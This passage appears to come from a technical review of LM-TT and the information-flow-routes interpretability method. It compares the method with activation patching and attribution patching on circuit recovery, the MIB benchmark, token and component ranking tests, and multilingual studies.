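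LM-TT is also faster. It gets its scores from one forward pass, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that circuit-tracer took from a few seconds on the smallest Qwen 3 model to a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter version. Either is quick enough for studying one sentence, but the difference would add up over thousands of sentences.

LM-TT's clearest advantage over standard attribution graphs is that it can identify individual attention heads, such as the one that carried information from "keys" to "cabinet", in any model it supports. Standard graphs merge all the heads that carry information between two features. Neither tool explains why a head attended to a particular word. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a newer type of graph on Neuronpedia, which has separate attention features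 and information about why each one attends where it does. At launch in April 2026, these graphs were available for only one model, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

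## How far can the tool's picture be trusted?

The paper that introduced LM-TT reports no user study or test of accuracy, so the evidence comes from studies of the underlying method, information flow routes. In GPT-2, the routes include most of the attention heads that researchers had already linked to two tasks. But in a 2025 benchmark, the method was much worse than the best alternatives at identifying the parts of a model that perform a task, and in a few cases it was worse than random selection.

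### Recovering known circuits

Ferrando and Voita began with two tasks whose circuits other researchers had already mapped in the smallest GPT-2 by activation patching. One is indirect object identification, the earlier example of completing a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". The other is the greater-than task, where the model must complete a range of years, such as 1732 to 17–, with a number above 32.

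Ferrando and Voita extracted the routes at a threshold of 0.03 and counted how often each head appeared in them. On the names task, most heads in the routes came from the circuit found by patching, such as those that detect the repeated name and those that copy the other name to the output. Several heads outside the circuit also appeared in nearly every graph.

They then ran contrast sentences with three different names and subtracted one set of frequencies from the other. This removed the extra heads, because they were just as active when no name was repeated. The previous-token heads, which carry information from one token to the next, were also important for both kinds of sentence, although patching had identified them as part of the circuit. Results were similar for OPT-125m, which has the same number of layers and heads.

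Chen and colleagues saw a similar separation with their own attribution method. When they switched to sentences without a repeated name, heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the strongest components outside the circuit appeared at most 19 points less often.

This is good evidence that the routes capture the main heads for at least one task in a small model. But a single graph mixes task-specific heads with generic ones, and an LM-TT user would have to subtract the generic ones outside the interface.

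### The choice of contrast

On the greater-than task, the heads from the circuit found by patching were again among the most important, along with many others. In the original patching study, Michael Hanna and colleagues used contrast sentences in which the first year ends in 01. When Ferrando and Voita ran those sentences, all the heads that mattered for the original task mattered for them too.

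They had expected this, because a war that began in 1701 cannot have ended in 1700, so the model still has to compare the two numbers. When they changed the first year to one ending in 00, the greater-than heads became less important. Ferrando and Voita take this as a sign that patching is fragile.

The choice of contrast matters, but the "01" result is weaker evidence against the patching study than they suggest. They measured how often each head was active, whereas patching tests what difference a head's output makes. A head could be equally active in both sentences while copying "32" in one and "01" in the other, and swapping those outputs would change which end years the model prefers. Subtracting route frequencies also gave different results for 01 and 00, so that method is no less sensitive to the contrast than patching.

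### The speed claim

Ferrando and Voita say their method is about 100 times faster than patching. It took 5 seconds to process 50 examples of the names task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, a program by Arthur Conmy and colleagues that finds circuits by patching automatically. The 8-minute figure comes from the ACDC paper, so this was not a side-by-side test on the same machine. ACDC also does a different job, measuring how each connection affects the output.

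Exact patching can be slow. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) timed it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It took about 15 seconds on short factual prompts but almost 90 minutes on longer reading-comprehension passages.

A cheaper alternative is attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, it calculates

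estimated effect = (*aᵤ* − *a′ᵤ*) · *gᵥ*

Here *aᵤ* is the output of *u* on the original sentence and *a′ᵤ* is its output on the contrast sentence. The gradient *gᵥ* measures how sensitive the model's answer is to the input of *v*. The number of passes stays the same however many connections the model has. A more accurate version, EAP-IG-inputs, averages the gradient over several blends of the two sentences, usually five, so it needs a few more passes. The routes are therefore not much faster to compute than these approximations.

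### Patterns in Llama 2

Because their method does not require contrasts, Ferrando and Voita could study ordinary text. They ran 1,000 sentences from the web through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and looked for components that mattered in general. Previous-token heads were nearly always by far the most important heads in their layers. In the lower layers, they also found subword-merging heads, which combine the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split. These heads matter for the second and later pieces of a word and very little elsewhere.

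Other heads specialise by subject. Some that were among the least important for web text were highly important for addition, and other heads were important for code and non-English text. Addition and subtraction mostly used the same heads, although Ferrando and Voita found a few that were active for only one of them. They found no heads dedicated to a single foreign language.

Ferrando and Voita also projected the weights of some specialised heads onto the vocabulary. Some code heads promote words such as "return", "Java" and "iPhone", and some non-English heads promote words from several languages but not English. This supports the subject labels, because the projection doesn't use the importance scores. It doesn't establish that the model needs these heads, and they leave the question of whether the addition and subtraction heads are responsible for reasoning to future work.

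Between the first few layers and the last few, the attention and feed-forward blocks contribute almost nothing to the vector for the first period in a text. For later tokens, this period functions like the special marker that begins a text, even when it does not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". Its route in LM-TT may be little more than a vertical line, which a user could mistake for a bug.

### A benchmark against other methods

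Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, put the routes through a stricter test. Each method in the benchmark scores a model's connections, and those scores determine circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to half of them. For each circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with values from a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with different names. A good circuit should still produce the original answer. They measure this with

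faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) ÷ (*m*(full model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the gap between the model's scores for the original answer and the counterfactual one, and "nothing" means replacing every component. A faithfulness of 1 matches the full model, while 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing.

The circuit-model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. A method would score 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing even with half of the model's connections. Random circuits scored close to that:

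| Task | Model | Routes | Random | EAP-IG-inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Indirect objects | Qwen 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Indirect objects | Gemma 2 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Indirect objects | Llama 3.1 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma 2 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
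| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Science, easy | Gemma 2 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Science, easy | Llama 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Science, hard | Llama 3.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The routes did worse than random circuits in 3 of the 11 settings, and only slightly better in a few others. On a separate private test set, they did worse than random in 2 of 11. EAP-IG-inputs, the best gradient method overall, beat them in every setting. Even on GPT-2's names task, where Ferrando and Voita had recovered the known heads, the routes scored 0.42 and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.03 (lower is better). Generic heads may explain part of that gap, since they take up space in a small circuit without helping to separate the two answers.

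*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by Arora, Wu and colleagues, gives similar averages for Llama 3.1: 0.59 for the routes, 0.74 for random circuits and 0.08 for their own method, RelP. They took the older methods' scores from MIB, so the 0.59 is not a second test of the routes.

The MIB benchmark did not test LM-TT's graphs directly. Its nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks rather than token vectors, and an edge can run from any component to one many layers above it. Mueller and colleagues applied the importance formula to the output of each earlier component and the total input of the later one. They looked for one circuit per task, whereas LM-TT draws a new graph for every prediction.

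The adaptation made it harder to choose which connections to keep. The scores entering each component add up to 1, however little that component matters, so scores from different components aren't directly comparable. Mueller and colleagues therefore built each circuit down from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring connection attached to the circuit, rather than taking the highest scores in the whole model.

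The test may also be unfair to the routes. It rewards methods for finding what distinguishes the original input from the counterfactual, whereas the routes include everything that contributed to the prediction, even components that do the same thing on both inputs. The benchmark also used the plain scores, without the subtraction that Ferrando and Voita use to isolate task-specific heads.

This objection is fair but probably does not explain the whole gap. One version of attribution patching in the benchmark replaces components with their average values instead of values from a counterfactual input. It still scored 0.04 on Llama 3.1's names task, compared with 0.83 for the routes. But unlike the routes, it measures effects on the choice between two particular answers, and this may be the more important difference.

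The routes did better on a model with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve the names task in a way they had specified, so they knew which connections it used. They then measured how reliably each method ranked those connections above the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The routes and EAP-IG-inputs both scored 0.71. But the model is small, with six layers of four heads each. Exact activation patching also scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking, which makes it hard to know how much weight to give the test.

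### Tests on tokens and components

Two studies from 2026 used the routes to rank input tokens, with very different results. Chen and colleagues took 300 sentences and erased tokens one at a time by setting their vectors to zero. With a good ranking, GPT-2's probability for the target word should fall quickly when the top-ranked tokens are erased first and slowly when they are erased last, so a larger area between the two probability curves means a better ranking. The area was 0.084 for the routes and 0.085 for Chen and colleagues' own method. Two other attribution methods scored 0.066 and 0.049, and a random ranking scored about zero.

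That is a strong result, but it does not show which answer each token supports, because the routes' scores are the same for every output word. In sentences with three different names, one name received 7.2% of the credit both for predicting itself and for predicting another name. AttnLRP, one of the other methods, gave it 54.5% and −4.3% respectively.

Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on factual statements, reading comprehension and film reviews. They first erased the top-ranked tokens to see how far the probability of the correct answer fell, then kept only those tokens to see how much of it survived. They did the same with attention heads and neurons. The scores below subtract the first result from the second, so higher is better:

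| What the method ranked | Routes | Random | Attribution patching | Jantsch and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, facts | −4.3 | 8.6 | not tested | 28.1 |
| Tokens, reading | 12.4 | 1.8 | not tested | 74.8 |
| Tokens, reviews | −0.5 | 1.5 | not tested | 30.2 |
| Components, facts | 34.4 | 7.8 | 81.4 | 123.5 |
| Components, names task | 29.1 | 5.7 | 84.4 | 86.9 |

For tokens, the routes did worse than random on two of the three datasets. Model size may not explain the conflict with Chen and colleagues' result, because Jantsch and colleagues report the same ranking of methods on five other models, including a larger GPT-2. The type of text might matter more. LM-TT does not give each input token an overall score, so both tests also depend on how the researchers combined the routes' scores across layers.

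For components, the routes did better than random selection but much worse than attribution patching. Removing their top-ranked heads and neurons brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero. On the names task, though, keeping only those components preserved hardly more of that probability than keeping random ones (29.2 versus 27.5). The model needed these components, but they were not enough to produce the answer. Ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9 on the same task, better than every other method.

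Developers of competing methods ran all these comparisons, which is some reason for caution. The MIB team includes Michael Hanna and Yonatan Belinkov, who helped develop EAP-IG-inputs. But MIB's data and code are public, so supporters of the routes can try a better adaptation.

### Use by other researchers

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the routes to ask whether language models process English and Chinese with the same components. They ran 50 examples of the names task in each language through BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, and compared how often each head appeared. The correlation was 0.72 between the two languages, and 0.48 between the English names task and an unrelated task about English verb tenses.

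The second correlation is a useful baseline because it shows how much two sets of routes can overlap when the tasks have little in common. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the shared heads matter for a wide range of tasks. They note that, compared with patching, the method tends to find "more generic components and larger circuits". They therefore also used patching to identify what individual heads did, and the two methods mostly supported the same conclusions.

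The verb task also shows why researchers might choose the routes despite their weaknesses. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", the correct English verb is "walked", but a Chinese verb keeps the same form. Patching requires a contrast sentence with a different correct verb, which Zhang and colleagues therefore could not write in Chinese. The routes worked in both languages. In Qwen2-0.5B, they showed that a head that copies the verb was often active in both languages, while a head linked to the past tense was often active only in English.
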